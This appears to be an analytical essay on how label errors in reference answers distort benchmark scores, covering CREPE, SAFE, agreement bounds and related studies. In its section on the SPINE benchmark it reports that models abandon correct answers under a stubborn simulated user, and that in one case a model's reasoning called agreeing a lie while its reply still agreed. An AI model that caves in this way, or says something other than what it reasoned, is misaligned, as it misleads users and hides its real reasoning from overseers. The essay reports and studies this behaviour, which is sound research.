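Suppose three people judge questions whose gold labels come straight from a reference. Let e be the reference error, the share of questions on which the reference's label is false. A perfect judge always gives the true answer. A reader sees the reference and reproduces its label at a rate r, and a searcher never sees it but has a true accuracy of a. For now, assume that their mistakes are independent of the reference's mistakes. They score:

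- perfect judge: 1 − e
- reader: r
- searcher: a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The searcher's formula has one term for when the searcher and the label are both right, and another for when both are wrong. They match in the second case because only one wrong answer is available. The same reasoning gives the reader's true accuracy as r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e.

The table uses r = 92% and a = 90%.

| Reference error | Perfect judge's score | Searcher's score | Reader's score | Reader's true accuracy |
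|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 90 | 92 | 92.0% |
| 5% | 95 | 86 | 92 | 87.8% |
| 10% | 90 | 82 | 92 | 83.6% |
| 15% | 85 | 78 | 92 | 79.4% |
| 20% | 80 | 74 | 92 | 75.2% |

When the reference error is 10%, the reader is the least accurate of the three but gets the highest score. The reader is less accurate than the searcher once the error passes 2.4%, and outscores the perfect judge once it passes 8%. The reader's score is 92 at every error rate, so it can't be used to tell whether the reference is accurate.

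Solving the formula for true accuracy gives (s − e) / (1 − 2e) for a searcher who scores s. On CREPE, people matched the labels on roughly 76% of questions when they searched and 89% when they had the comment. If 5% of the labels are wrong, true accuracy was about 79% for the searchers and 85% for the readers. If 15% are wrong, it was about 87% for the searchers and 77% for the readers. The two groups are equally accurate at a reference error of about 9%, which is well inside the plausible range for top-voted comments, so CREPE's scores don't show which group was better at telling true assumptions from false ones.

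### Errors that overlap

The calculation for CREPE assumes that searchers and commenters make unrelated mistakes, but a searcher may find the very page that misled the commenter. Let o be the share of all questions on which the searcher and the label are both wrong. They are then both right on a − e + o of the questions, and the searcher's score is the sum of the two:

score = a − e + 2o

With a = 90% and e = 10%, the same true accuracy can produce almost any score from 80 up.

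| Questions on which both are wrong | Searcher's score |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| 1% (independent errors) | 82 |
| 5% | 90 |
| 10% (identical errors) | 100 |

A searcher who shares more than half of the reference's errors outscores the perfect judge. A model could easily do this if its developers trained it on the same forum or on labels made by the same procedure.

Judges' errors can overlap even when they don't copy each other, because some kinds of question are harder for everyone. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) therefore measures the correlation between judges' errors separately for each true answer, and counts errors as independent only if every correlation is zero. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) likewise describes label errors with a matrix that gives the probability of each recorded label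 for each true label.

Suppose 30 of 100 questions have a false presupposition. The commenters miss eight of these and wrongly correct two of the other 70 questions. A searcher judges 24 of the 30 and 66 of the 70 correctly. Within each group, the searcher's mistakes are independent of the commenters' mistakes. The searcher's true accuracy is still 90% and the reference error is still 10%, but the score is 83.4 instead of 82 because both find false presuppositions harder to judge. This difference is small, and copying and shared sources are a bigger worry.

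### Agreement between annotators as a supposed ceiling

Researchers have often used a different human figure, the rate at which two annotators agree with each other, as a ceiling. They reason that a machine can't be expected to do better than people if the people don't agree on the answer. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, and a professional search service each searched the literature on language processing for the origin of this claim. Neither found a source that established it, although several prominent researchers had asserted it.

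The quotations that Boguslav and Cohen collected make two different claims. Ormandjieva, Hussain and Kosseim call agreement an upper bound "on the accuracy of any classifier". Resnik and Lin call it the limit on "our ability to measure automated performance". The second claim is much easier to defend. If the labels are unreliable, a score can still rise, but a higher score may no longer mean higher accuracy, as with the reader in the first table.

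The first claim is false. The search service examined about 100 papers and found six that reported 20 systems scoring above the annotators' agreement. The median agreement in these cases was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.84. One of the systems detected deception, a task on which people do only slightly better than chance. Whether someone lied doesn't depend on what the annotators think, so their disagreement doesn't prevent a machine from scoring higher if it uses better clues.

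Twenty systems are enough to refute a universal claim, but they don't show how often systems score above human agreement, because the sample came from a search for counterexamples. The comparison is also rough, since most of the papers measured agreement with kappa and systems with F1. Boguslav and Cohen argue that the results aren't noise, since agreement and system scores rise together. That argument is weak, because if you select systems that score a little above agreement, the two numbers will rise together even if every excess is due to luck.

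### Why a consistent model can beat inconsistent people

Simulations avoid these problems because the researcher knows how every label was generated. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two annotators who label items "yes" or "no". Each item has a number x, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and each annotator says "yes" with probability 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), where e is about 2.718. An annotator usually says "yes" when x is high and is about equally likely to say "yes" or "no" when x is near zero.

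A simple statistical model was trained on 1,000 of these labels, half from each annotator, and then labelled 100 new items. Over 100 repetitions, its F1 against the annotators averaged 0.67, higher than the annotators' F1 against each other, which was 0.58.

The model did better because it always gives the likelier answer, so only the annotator's lapses lower their agreement, whereas two annotators can each have lapses. Suppose each annotator independently says "yes" to an item 80% of the time. Two annotators then give the same answer 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the time, while a model that always says "yes" agrees with each of them 80% of the time. In general, if the likelier answer has probability m, two annotators agree at a rate of m² + (1 − m)², which is never more than the model's rate of m.

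Richie and colleagues then varied the conditions. They made one annotator more lenient than the other, made both less erratic, added randomness to the model's answers, and let the annotators use a second clue that the model couldn't see. The model's score was higher than the human score in 46 of the 54 combinations. A difference in leniency helped the model, because it learned a threshold between those of the two annotators and so agreed with each of them more than they agreed with each other.

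The model lost eight times, and in seven of those its answers were random. In the eighth, the model and the annotators were both consistent, but the annotators applied the same threshold and relied on a clue that the model lacked.

This last case is close to CREPE's main track, where the people who labelled the questions could see the top comment but the model couldn't. A model without the comment may struggle to match the with-reference score, but only because it can't predict what the commenter wrote. A better understanding of power plants would help it only where the commenter understood them too. A model given the comment doesn't have this problem. Two first-round annotators agreed on 75% of questions, and a model that read comments more consistently than they did could match the final labels more often.

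The simulations do not test whether answers are true. The winning model predicts what annotators usually say, so if most of them share a misconception, the model will reproduce it more reliably than they do.

### What agreement can prove about people's accuracy

Agreement among annotators does put one limit on their accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) derives two bounds on true accuracy, one for annotators and one for a model, without needing the true answers.

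The first bound assumes that annotators' successes are not negatively related: if one annotator is right about an item, another is at least as likely to be right about it as usual. Suppose annotators i and j have true accuracies a<sub>i</sub> and a<sub>j</sub>. Whenever both are right, they agree. By the assumption, both are right at least a<sub>i</sub> × a<sub>j</sub> of the time, so their rate of agreement is at least that product. Averaging over all pairs of annotators turns the products into the square of the average accuracy, which gives

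average true accuracy ≤ √(mean pairwise agreement)

Strictly, the mean must include each annotator paired with themselves, at 100% agreement. Leaving out self-pairs gives a lower figure, which is still a valid bound if the annotators are equally accurate. For CREPE's first-round agreement of 75%, the bound is 94% with self-pairs and 87% without. The average annotator's true accuracy could be far below either bound.

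How far below depends on why the annotators agree. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) expresses two judges' agreement rate as the sum of the rate that independent errors would produce and a term for correlated errors. Someone who knows only the agreement rate can't tell how much each part contributes.

Two readers who rely on the same comment make strongly correlated errors, which can leave the bound valid but too loose to be useful. Two searchers with a true accuracy of 90% and independent errors agree 82% of the time, and the square root of 82% gives a bound of 90.6%, which is almost exact. Two readers who each reproduce the comment's label 92% of the time agree on 85.3% of questions, which gives a bound of 92.3%. If the comments are wrong 10% of the time, the readers' true accuracy is 83.6%. If the comments are wrong 30% of the time, it falls to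 66.8%, but the readers agree just as often, so the bound is still 92.3%.

### What agreement can prove about a model

The second bound compares a model with an aggregate label, such as the annotators' majority vote. For yes/no questions, the condition is that the model is right at least half the time on the questions where the aggregate label is wrong. Then

model's true accuracy ≥ model's agreement with the aggregate label

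We can prove this by splitting the questions according to whether the label is right. When it is, agreeing with the label is the same as being right. On the remaining questions, agreeing with the label means being wrong, and by the condition, the model agrees with a wrong label no more often than it answers correctly. Adding the two groups gives the result.

The formula for overlapping errors gives the same result. A score of a − e + 2o exceeds the true accuracy a exactly when o is more than half of e, so the bound holds if the model shares no more than half of the label's errors. The searcher in the first table easily meets this condition. The reader doesn't, because it is right on only 8% of the questions with false labels, and its score of 92 overstates a true accuracy of 83.6%. A model that sees the comment is in the same position as the reader, and a model that learned from comment-based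 labels may be too.

Xu, Walder and Xu count a model as more accurate than the average annotator if its agreement with the aggregate label is higher than the first bound. They applied this test to models from 2015 to 2020 on two tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

| Task | Bound on people, without / with self-pairs | Best model's agreement with the aggregate | Confidence that the model is better |
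|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, two classes | 93.9% / 96.0% | 97.1% | 62% |
| Sentiment, five classes | 66.0% / 79.0% | 59.1% | Not certified |
| Sentence inference | 87.9% / 90.4% | 91.9% | 99.99% |

The confidence figures use the looser assumption that self-pairs can be left out, and allow for the limited number of test items. By Hoeffding's inequality, the agreement observed on N items exceeds its true rate by more than t with a probability of at most exp(−2Nt²). The inference test has 10,000 items, so a small lead is enough. With the 186 questions of CREPE's human baseline, each of the two bounds would need a margin of about 9 points at the 95% level, and hardly any model could pass.

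Xu, Walder and Xu also checked their conditions on two tasks with known answers. Ten online workers named the most common colour in 100 pictures of 20 to 40 scattered objects, and the most common shape in another 100. Both conditions held. For example, a worker named the right shape 54% of the time overall, and 59% when another worker had named it correctly. But people share many more misconceptions about factual questions than about counting shapes. For other tasks, Xu, Walder and Xu recommend collecting a small set of true answers to check the conditions.

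Skipping that check can let a model pass the test even though it is less accurate than the human searchers. Suppose a benchmark maker gets a bound of 90.6% from the agreement between the searchers above, then scores a model against labels taken from comments that are wrong 10% of the time. A model that matches 95% of the labels passes. If its mismatches are independent of the comments' errors, its true accuracy is 86%, four points below the searchers'.

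### SAFE and the human fact-checkers

A well-known claim that a machine had outperformed human fact-checkers started from labels of this doubtful kind. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere presented SAFE, a program that uses a language model to split a long answer into individual facts, discard the irrelevant ones, and check the rest with Google searches. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, they compared SAFE's verdicts on 16,011 facts with people's labels from an earlier project, and the two matched on 72% of the facts. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and found that SAFE was right in 76, the people in 19, and neither in 5.

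On a benchmark that treated the human labels as correct, SAFE would have scored 72%. If SAFE and the human annotators were right whenever they agreed, SAFE's true accuracy was about 93% and the annotators' was about 77%. These are the highest values the data allow, because nobody audited the agreements and any shared mistakes would lower both figures. SAFE's true accuracy would be below 72% only if SAFE and the annotators had made the same mistake on more than 21% of all the facts, which seems unlikely.

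The result is therefore good evidence that SAFE was more accurate than those labels, but much weaker evidence that SAFE was better than people at checking facts. The human labels came from FActScore. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* that its annotators had to rely on preset Wikipedia pages. For example, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty might correctly mention that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. An annotator limited to Flaherty's page couldn't confirm this, because it appears on the film's page instead.

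Zhao and colleagues had three people with full internet access judge 786 facts from the same kind of biography, and used the majority verdict as the label. SAFE matched these labels 84.5% of the time. An automatic version of FActScore, which also consults a single Wikipedia page, matched 70.0%. The 72% figure came from a different sample of facts, so it isn't directly comparable with the 84.5%, but the rise suggests that many of SAFE's apparent errors came from limits on the evidence the earlier annotators could use.

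The people were also not experts. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* quotes Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, as suggesting that "superhuman" might mean only "better than an underpaid crowd worker". *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) cites a later criticism of the method, an argument by Song and colleagues that the relevance step throws out many claims that could be checked.

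SAFE also did badly on harder material. When Huang and colleagues ran it with a newer model, GPT-4.1, on claims from AI-written research reports, it was right on 55.9% of them. A program that called every claim "supported" would have been right on about 60%. Search snippets seldom settle a technical claim, and SAFE tends to answer "unsupported" when it finds nothing. A system can be more accurate than crowdworkers' labels on biographies and less accurate than always giving the same answer on research reports, so a claim that a system is "superhuman" should specify both the task and the group of people it is compared with.

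### Auditing only the disagreements

Several later audits followed the SAFE researchers' approach and found that labels account for many of a good model's apparent errors.

Huang and colleagues checked cases where their own fact-checking agent disagreed with the labels of two older benchmarks. After the audit, the agent's estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% on one and from 82.0% to 93.0% on the other, so more than half of its apparent errors came from faulty labels, ambiguity and similar problems. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) cites earlier researchers who checked 80 examples that all three of their best automatic measures had got wrong and found annotation errors in 35.

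*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in political news. Its experts agreed only moderately on whether claims were supported (0.39 on a chance-corrected scale), mostly because they differed over how strictly to apply the standard. A senior fact-checker then reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of them, the AI judge was right or had found a real ambiguity. For example, one AI answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The experts were following a rule to mark ambiguous claims as true, so part of the disagreement was about the rule rather than the facts.

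All these audits are biased toward the model because they check only the cases where it disagrees with the label. They can raise the model's score but never lower it, since they miss the errors that the model shares with the label. A fair audit would also check a random sample of the agreements.

### Matching the consensus better than people match each other

*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, November 2026) reported an automated judge that agreed with the human consensus more than any two humans agreed with each other. The task was rating images rather than checking claims. Four annotators and the judge, a vision-language model, scored 168 AI-generated images from 0 to 2 for how well they matched a description. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, averaged 0.53 between pairs of annotators. The judge's kappa with the annotators' majority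 was 0.73.

A judge of human ability would produce a similar result, even though this one sounds superhuman. Suppose three annotators and a judge each have a true accuracy of 80% on yes/no questions, with independent errors. Two annotators agree with each other 68% of the time. The majority of the three is right 89.6% of the time, because two correct annotators outvote a single mistake, and the judge agrees with the majority 73.8% of the time. The judge's agreement rate is higher only because it is compared with the majority, which is more accurate than a single annotator.

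Xu, Zeng and Zhao also report fairer comparisons. The judge's kappa with single annotators was 0.53 to 0.58, about the same as between annotators. Its scores correlated at 0.70 with the average of all four annotators, while each annotator's scores correlated at 0.59 to 0.66 with the average of the other three. The judge's correlation is slightly higher, although averaging four people instead of three raises it a little. They conclude, reasonably, that replacing the judge with a fifth person wouldn't have made the measurements more reliable.

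In a further check, two annotators rated images for 40 new prompts, each under four conditions. In one condition the image generator had written its own plan first, and in another it had received the benchmark's correct description of the subject. The judge rated images made from the correct description 0.38 points higher on the 0–2 scale, but the annotators' ratings differed by only 0.03 points. The judge was grading these images against the same description used to generate them, which might explain its preference, although the annotators saw that description too. A judge can thus agree well with the consensus overall and still be wrong about the comparison a study was designed to make. Xu, Zeng and Zhao withdrew their claim that the correct description worked better.

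### A design that separates the quantities

A single human score combines how often the reference is wrong, how well people judge without it, and how readily they follow it. Researchers can measure each of these separately if they know the true answers and control what people see.

The first step is to establish the true answers without using the reference. Researchers can choose questions whose answers anyone can recalculate, plant errors in true statements, or have specialists examine the evidence before they see any existing label. Using a second, independent labeller takes less work but is only a partial check. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes a classifier whose training and test labels came from the same AI generator and so contained the same kinds of error. An independent labeller disagreed with 37 of the test labels, about 3.5%. Only 15 of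 the classifier's 140 errors were on these items, so bad labels were a minor problem in that case, although a second labeller can't reveal errors that both labellers make.

The researchers next write two references for each question, one correct and one wrong, in the same style and at the same length. They randomly assign people to see the correct reference, the wrong one or none, let everyone search, and ask them to judge for themselves. Each question appears in all three conditions, but nobody sees the same question twice.

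| What the researchers measure | Quantity it identifies |
|---|---|
| Existing references, checked against the true answers | Reference error, e |
| Accuracy of people with no reference | Search-only true accuracy, a |
| Accuracy of people with a correct reference | Benefit of good evidence, c |
| Accuracy of people with a wrong reference | Resistance to error, w |

These four numbers show what would happen with ordinary references, which are wrong at the rate e:

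- true accuracy with the reference: (1 − e)c + ew
- score against the reference's labels: (1 − e)c + e(1 − w)

The score is higher than people's true accuracy by e(1 − 2w), so it overstates their accuracy whenever they resist fewer than half of the wrong references. The reference improves people's judgment only if e is below (c − a) / (c − w).

Suppose the experiment gives e = 10%, a = 85%, c = 95% and w = 40%. On a benchmark like CREPE, people with ordinary references would score 91.5% and people without them would score 78%, a gap of 13.5 points. Their true accuracies would be 89.5% and 85%, a gap of only 4.5 points. The reference would improve true accuracy until its error rate reached about 18%.

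Earlier experiments measured some of these quantities, but usually without random assignment. Si and colleagues compared correct explanations with wrong ones, but the wrong ones were for claims where GPT-3.5 had failed, and those claims were harder even for people who saw no explanation. Writing both references for every question removes this problem.

The closest existing data may come from Huang and colleagues, whose specialists first judged 143 claims with known answers alone and then reviewed an AI agent's verdict and reasons. Their percentages convert to these counts:

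| | Agent right (104 claims) | Agent wrong (39 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist right alone | 64 (62%) | 23 (59%) |
| Specialist right after seeing the agent's verdict | 96 (92%) | 19 (49%) |

The two groups of claims were about equally hard for the specialists working alone, so the comparison is reasonably fair even without random assignment. With the agent's correct verdicts, the specialists fixed 32 of their 40 errors. Its wrong verdicts misled them on 4 of the 23 claims they had judged correctly, and they fixed none of the 16 errors they shared with the agent.

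The specialists resisted wrong verdicts 49% of the time, compared with 35% for Si and colleagues' crowdworkers. This may be because of their expertise, or because they committed to an answer before they saw the agent's. Adding a fourth group to the experiment, whose members record their own answer before they see a wrong reference, would show how much the order matters.

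## How current models compare with the human scores

Nobody appears to have published a macro-F1 score on CREPE for a leading model of 2025 or 2026 that could be compared with 85.1 and 70.9. Yu and colleagues scored people only on deciding whether a question has a false presupposition. Recent studies that use the dataset mostly grade how well a model corrects one, or look for warning signs inside the model.

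*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) uses one model to grade other models' answers to CREPE's questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tests whether a model's confidence or internal activity differs when a question has a false presupposition. The benchmark *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated user who argues with models to test whether they will abandon a correct answer.

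| Study | Models | CREPE questions | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner, July | Five open models with 2–14 billion parameters | 500 with a false presupposition, 500 without | How well a signal ranks the two kinds of question |
| Wang and colleagues, August | Gemini 3 Flash and four small open models | 751 with, 2,253 without | Grade for the written answer, from 1 to 5 |
| Tang and colleagues, September | Four commercial models and three small open ones | 100 with, none without | Share of corrections missing at first, or abandoned later |

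### One model, two very different scores

Wang and colleagues first asked each model the questions directly, without mentioning presuppositions. In a second method, the model decided whether the question contained a false presupposition and then wrote an answer consistent with that decision. Google's Gemini 3 Flash graded all the answers. A score of 5 meant that the answer clearly identified and corrected the false presupposition or, if the question had none, that the answer didn't challenge the question.

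The table counts grades of 4 and 5 as successes. The models had no retrieved text to read.

| Model | False presuppositions corrected, asked directly | Ordinary questions answered normally, asked directly | False presuppositions corrected, verdict first | Ordinary questions answered normally, verdict first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | 100% | 83% | 39% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 97% | 55% | 0% |
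| OLMo 3 7B | 32% | 97% | 46% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24% | 98% | 23% | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | 19% | 97% | 41% | 8% |

These figures can be converted to approximate macro-F1 scores if each correction counts as a flag. When asked directly, Gemini 3 Flash corrected 71% of the false presuppositions and challenged almost no ordinary questions. Its macro-F1 is then about 89, higher than that of people who read the comment. When it gave a verdict first, it corrected 83% but wrongly challenged about 60% of the ordinary questions, which lowers its macro-F1 to about 50, close to the 47.8 for random guessing.

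The score of 89 is too high because the grader knew the labels. Its instructions either quoted the false claim to look for or said that the question contained none. For example, an answer about short-lived insects might mention that some live for years. The grader can credit this remark as a correction if CREPE's label is "false presupposition", or treat it as a minor qualification and still award a 4 if the label is "none". CREPE's human judges had to choose one label for each question without seeing the gold label.

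The 50 may underrate the model, because half of Wang and colleagues' worked examples were questions with false presuppositions, which could have led the model to expect more of them than CREPE contains. The converted scores range from below both human scores to above both, so they don't show whether Gemini 3 Flash is better or worse than people at this task. The verdict-first method already produces a yes or no for every question, and scoring those verdicts against CREPE's labels would give a much better answer.

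Extra evidence didn't help Gemini 3 Flash when Wang and colleagues asked it directly. The share of false presuppositions that earned a 5 was 70% with no evidence, 51% with four retrieved passages and 70% with web search. People who searched for evidence for CREPE rarely failed to find it, but a model can do worse with a few poorly chosen passages than when it relies on its training alone.

### Signals inside small models

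Wagner's measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question with a false presupposition gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random ranking would score 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking would score 1.

| Signal | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.49–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
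| Words in the question, with no language model | 0.59 |
| Classifiers trained on the model's internal activations | 0.69–0.78 |

The models were about as confident answering questions with false premises as answering sound ones. Their internal activations distinguished the two kinds of question better than their answers did when they were asked directly about the premise. When Wagner instructed a model to check premises, it challenged both sound and false ones, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. Using these activations to decide when to give that instruction tripled the share of challenges that were correct.

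Converting an AUROC to macro-F1 requires choosing a threshold, the suspicion score above which the system flags a question. Suppose the scores for sound questions and for questions with false presuppositions follow bell curves of equal width, and the AUROC is 0.78, the best in Wagner's tests. With the best threshold, macro-F1 would be about 69 on CREPE, where a quarter of questions have a false presupposition, and about 71 on a balanced sample like Wagner's. With a threshold that flags only 2% of sound questions, it would fall to about 57 on CREPE.

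The classifier's 69 is close to the 70.9 of people who searched, but it depends on an assumed bell curve. The classifier also learned from CREPE's labels, while the searchers apparently had no such training. The models are small and mostly date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how the best current models perform.

### Corrections that models know but abandon

Tang and colleagues began each conversation with a CREPE question and checked whether the tested model's first answer contained the correction from the dataset. Claude Sonnet 5 was the judge. Each time the tested model held its position, another model, playing a stubborn user, wrote a new one-sentence objection, for up to 25 turns in all. The conversation ended early if the tested model asserted the false claim as a general truth.

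| Model | Correction missing from the first answer | Failed within 5 turns | Failed within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% |

The last two columns include the failures in the first. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that sensors in the road detect metal, but agreed with the user on the twelfth turn. Its written reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply contained none.

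The first column is the closest to factual judgment, and its scores look excellent. These models missed 2–8% of corrections, while Gemini 3 Flash missed 29% in Wang and colleagues' test. The two tests used different models, questions and standards for a correction, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to ability. Tang and colleagues also included no sound questions, so their results don't show how often these models would object to one.

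The low miss rates provide some evidence about CREPE's labels. If many of the 100 corrections were false, a well-informed model should have contradicted more than two of them. Either most of the corrections are true, or the models learned the same mistakes from the web. Because this check covers only questions that CREPE labels "false presupposition", it can't reveal false presuppositions that top commenters failed to correct, which may be the more common kind of label error.

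The later columns measure how firmly a model holds a position under pressure. They have no human counterpart because CREPE's workers judged each question without anyone arguing with them. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 86% of 50 sampled turns from these conversations.

### When catching more errors makes answers worse

The verdict-first method helped most models catch more false presuppositions but worsened many answers to ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues found this trade-off in almost every setting they tested, across four benchmarks. Whether the method is worth using depends on how often people ask questions with false presuppositions.

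To estimate this, they labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found false presuppositions in about 13%. They then weighted the average grades accordingly:

expected grade = 0.13 × grade on questions with a false presupposition + 0.87 × grade on the rest

One of the benchmarks, Cancer-Myth, consists of patient-style questions about cancer that a language model wrote and doctors checked. Asked directly, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 2.19 on questions with a false presupposition and 5.00 on the others. Wang and colleagues also used an automatic procedure to improve the model's instructions. Using only questions with false presuppositions in that procedure raised the first average to 4.90 but lowered the second to 2.56. With both kinds of question, the averages were 3.01 and 4.89.

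For direct questions, the expected grade is 0.13 × 2.19 + 0.87 × 5.00, or 4.63. The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

| Share with a false presupposition | Asked directly | Instructions tuned on both kinds | Instructions tuned on false presuppositions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.63 | 4.65 | 2.86 |
| 25% | 4.30 | 4.42 | 3.15 |
| 50% | 3.60 | 3.95 | 3.73 |
| 100% | 2.19 | 3.01 | 4.90 |

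Tuning only on questions with false presuppositions scores best on a benchmark made up entirely of such questions, but it does far worse than asking directly when their share is realistic. Tuning overtakes asking directly when about 47% of questions have a false presupposition. On CREPE, this happens at about 54%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that asking directly is the best method at the 13% share. In this example, it ties with the instructions tuned on both kinds, which do better at every higher share in the table. The trade-off therefore looks common among current methods, but a better method could avoid it.

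With only 100 questions, the 13% is uncertain, and the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. The first and second annotators agreed on 85% of the labels, and the first had skipped questions that needed specialist knowledge, where false presuppositions may be more common. These uncertainties would not be enough to make the instructions tuned only on false presuppositions score as well as asking directly. But the weighting treats a point lost on either kind of question as equally serious, and for a cancer patient, an uncorrected false belief could do much more harm than an unnecessary objection. If points lost on false presuppositions counted about six times as much as points lost on other questions, those instructions would match asking directly, even at 13%.

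CREPE's human scores also depend on the share of questions with a false presupposition. Suppose that share were only 13%, and people still caught false presuppositions and wrongly flagged ordinary questions at their current rates. By a rough calculation, the with-reference score would fall from 85 to about 81, and the search-only score from 71 to about 66.

#### Why models reject true assumptions

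To find the cause of the trade-off, Wang and colleagues gave models the assumptions behind each question and asked only whether they were true. On Cancer-Myth, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93% of the false assumptions but accepted only 33% of the true ones. If each question had one assumption and 13% of assumptions were false, only about 17% of the model's rejections would be correct. Wang and colleagues attribute the wrong rejections to models rejecting whatever they can't confirm. When the model reasoned at length first, it accepted only 22% of the true assumptions.

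The 33% probably makes the model look worse than it is. One of the researchers wrote out the assumptions behind the ordinary cancer questions, and nobody checked separately that each was true. In one case, a man wrote that his wife's oncologist had strongly recommended ending her pregnancy to improve her chances of surviving breast cancer. The recorded assumption was that doctors recommend this as part of breast cancer treatment. A careful fact-checker could reasonably reject that as a general claim, and the benchmark would count the rejection as an error.

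The labels are more reliable on a benchmark that Wang and colleagues built from database facts, such as who someone's children were. On this benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 74% of true assumptions when given no evidence and 76% with web search, while rejecting more than 90% of false ones. It was still biased towards rejection, but much less so.

### Giving and withholding evidence from a model

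People scored 14 points lower on CREPE when they had to search instead of reading the comment. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) reports a similar comparison for a small open model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, and records where its errors arose. The model checked 293 claims: 193 from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, two datasets about Wikipedia, and 100 from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims.

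The system uses a search controller to decide what to look for and when to stop. A retrieval program returns candidate passages, and a selection step chooses up to eight for the model to read. The model then judges the claim, and a set of rules can replace its verdict with "not enough information" if the passages don't seem to support it.

In the easy condition, the system searched a small store of the evidence human annotators had used. In the hard condition, it searched all of Wikipedia or a large archive of web pages. With one search per claim, accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0, and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC.

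#### Errors with the evidence in hand

The small stores made it easy to see how well the system used evidence. The system misjudged 62 claims for which the annotators had recorded evidence.

| Where the evidence was | Errors |
|---|---|
| Retrieval didn't find all of it | 0 |
| Selection left some of it out | 2 |
| The system failed to complete the task | 4 |
| The model had all of it and the verdict was still wrong | 56 |

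One claim was that Labor Day can't honour workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model read a sentence stating that the holiday does honour them and reasoned that the claim was false, but gave the verdict "supported". Because the verdict contradicted the reasoning, a rule changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

More searching couldn't fix errors like this. Pavlíček and colleagues tried controllers that planned questions or decided whether to search again. The controllers made two to nine times as many calls to the model but didn't consistently improve accuracy.

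Ten models from eight families then judged the same sets of passages. All of them sometimes answered "not enough information" when the gold label was "supported" or "refuted". The rate ranged from 8% of such claims, for the 9-billion-parameter model, to 38%. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether the passages contained all the necessary evidence, so some of these answers may have been reasonable.

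#### What changed with a full search

The fall in accuracy on the Wikipedia claims looks like a search problem, but separating the claims by label suggests otherwise.

| Wikipedia claims | Correct with the small stores | Correct with all of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 128 labelled "supported" or "refuted" | 101 | 101 |
| 65 labelled "not enough information" | 49 | 14 |

The whole loss came from claims labelled "not enough information". For 39 of these 65 claims, the small store contained nothing on the subject, so the right answer was obvious. With all of Wikipedia available, the model found related pages and judged 48 of the 65 claims to be supported or refuted. Pavlíček and colleagues count these verdicts as errors, and many probably are, but some may be correct because Wikipedia may contain evidence that the annotators missed. People who looked for evidence for CREPE lost points in a similar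 way when they found good evidence that the gold label didn't reflect.

AVeriTeC had the largest drop, 29 points, and is the closest parallel to CREPE's comments. Its small stores held answers written by annotators, which sometimes revealed a fact-checker's conclusion. The full archive held web pages, and it included all the cited pages for only 39 of the 99 claims that had any. The drop therefore reflects both the loss of ready-made answers and the difficulty of searching for evidence that was often missing.

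All 293 claims had been used during the system's development. A larger model might read evidence more reliably. When the same model judged identical requests a second time with the small stores, it changed 20 of its 293 verdicts, so differences of a few points between methods could be noise.

### Humanity's Last Exam and its answer key

Model scores on Humanity's Last Exam are approaching the limit set by wrong labels. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built this set of 2,500 expert-written questions because models were scoring above 90% on older tests (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% on the full set in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

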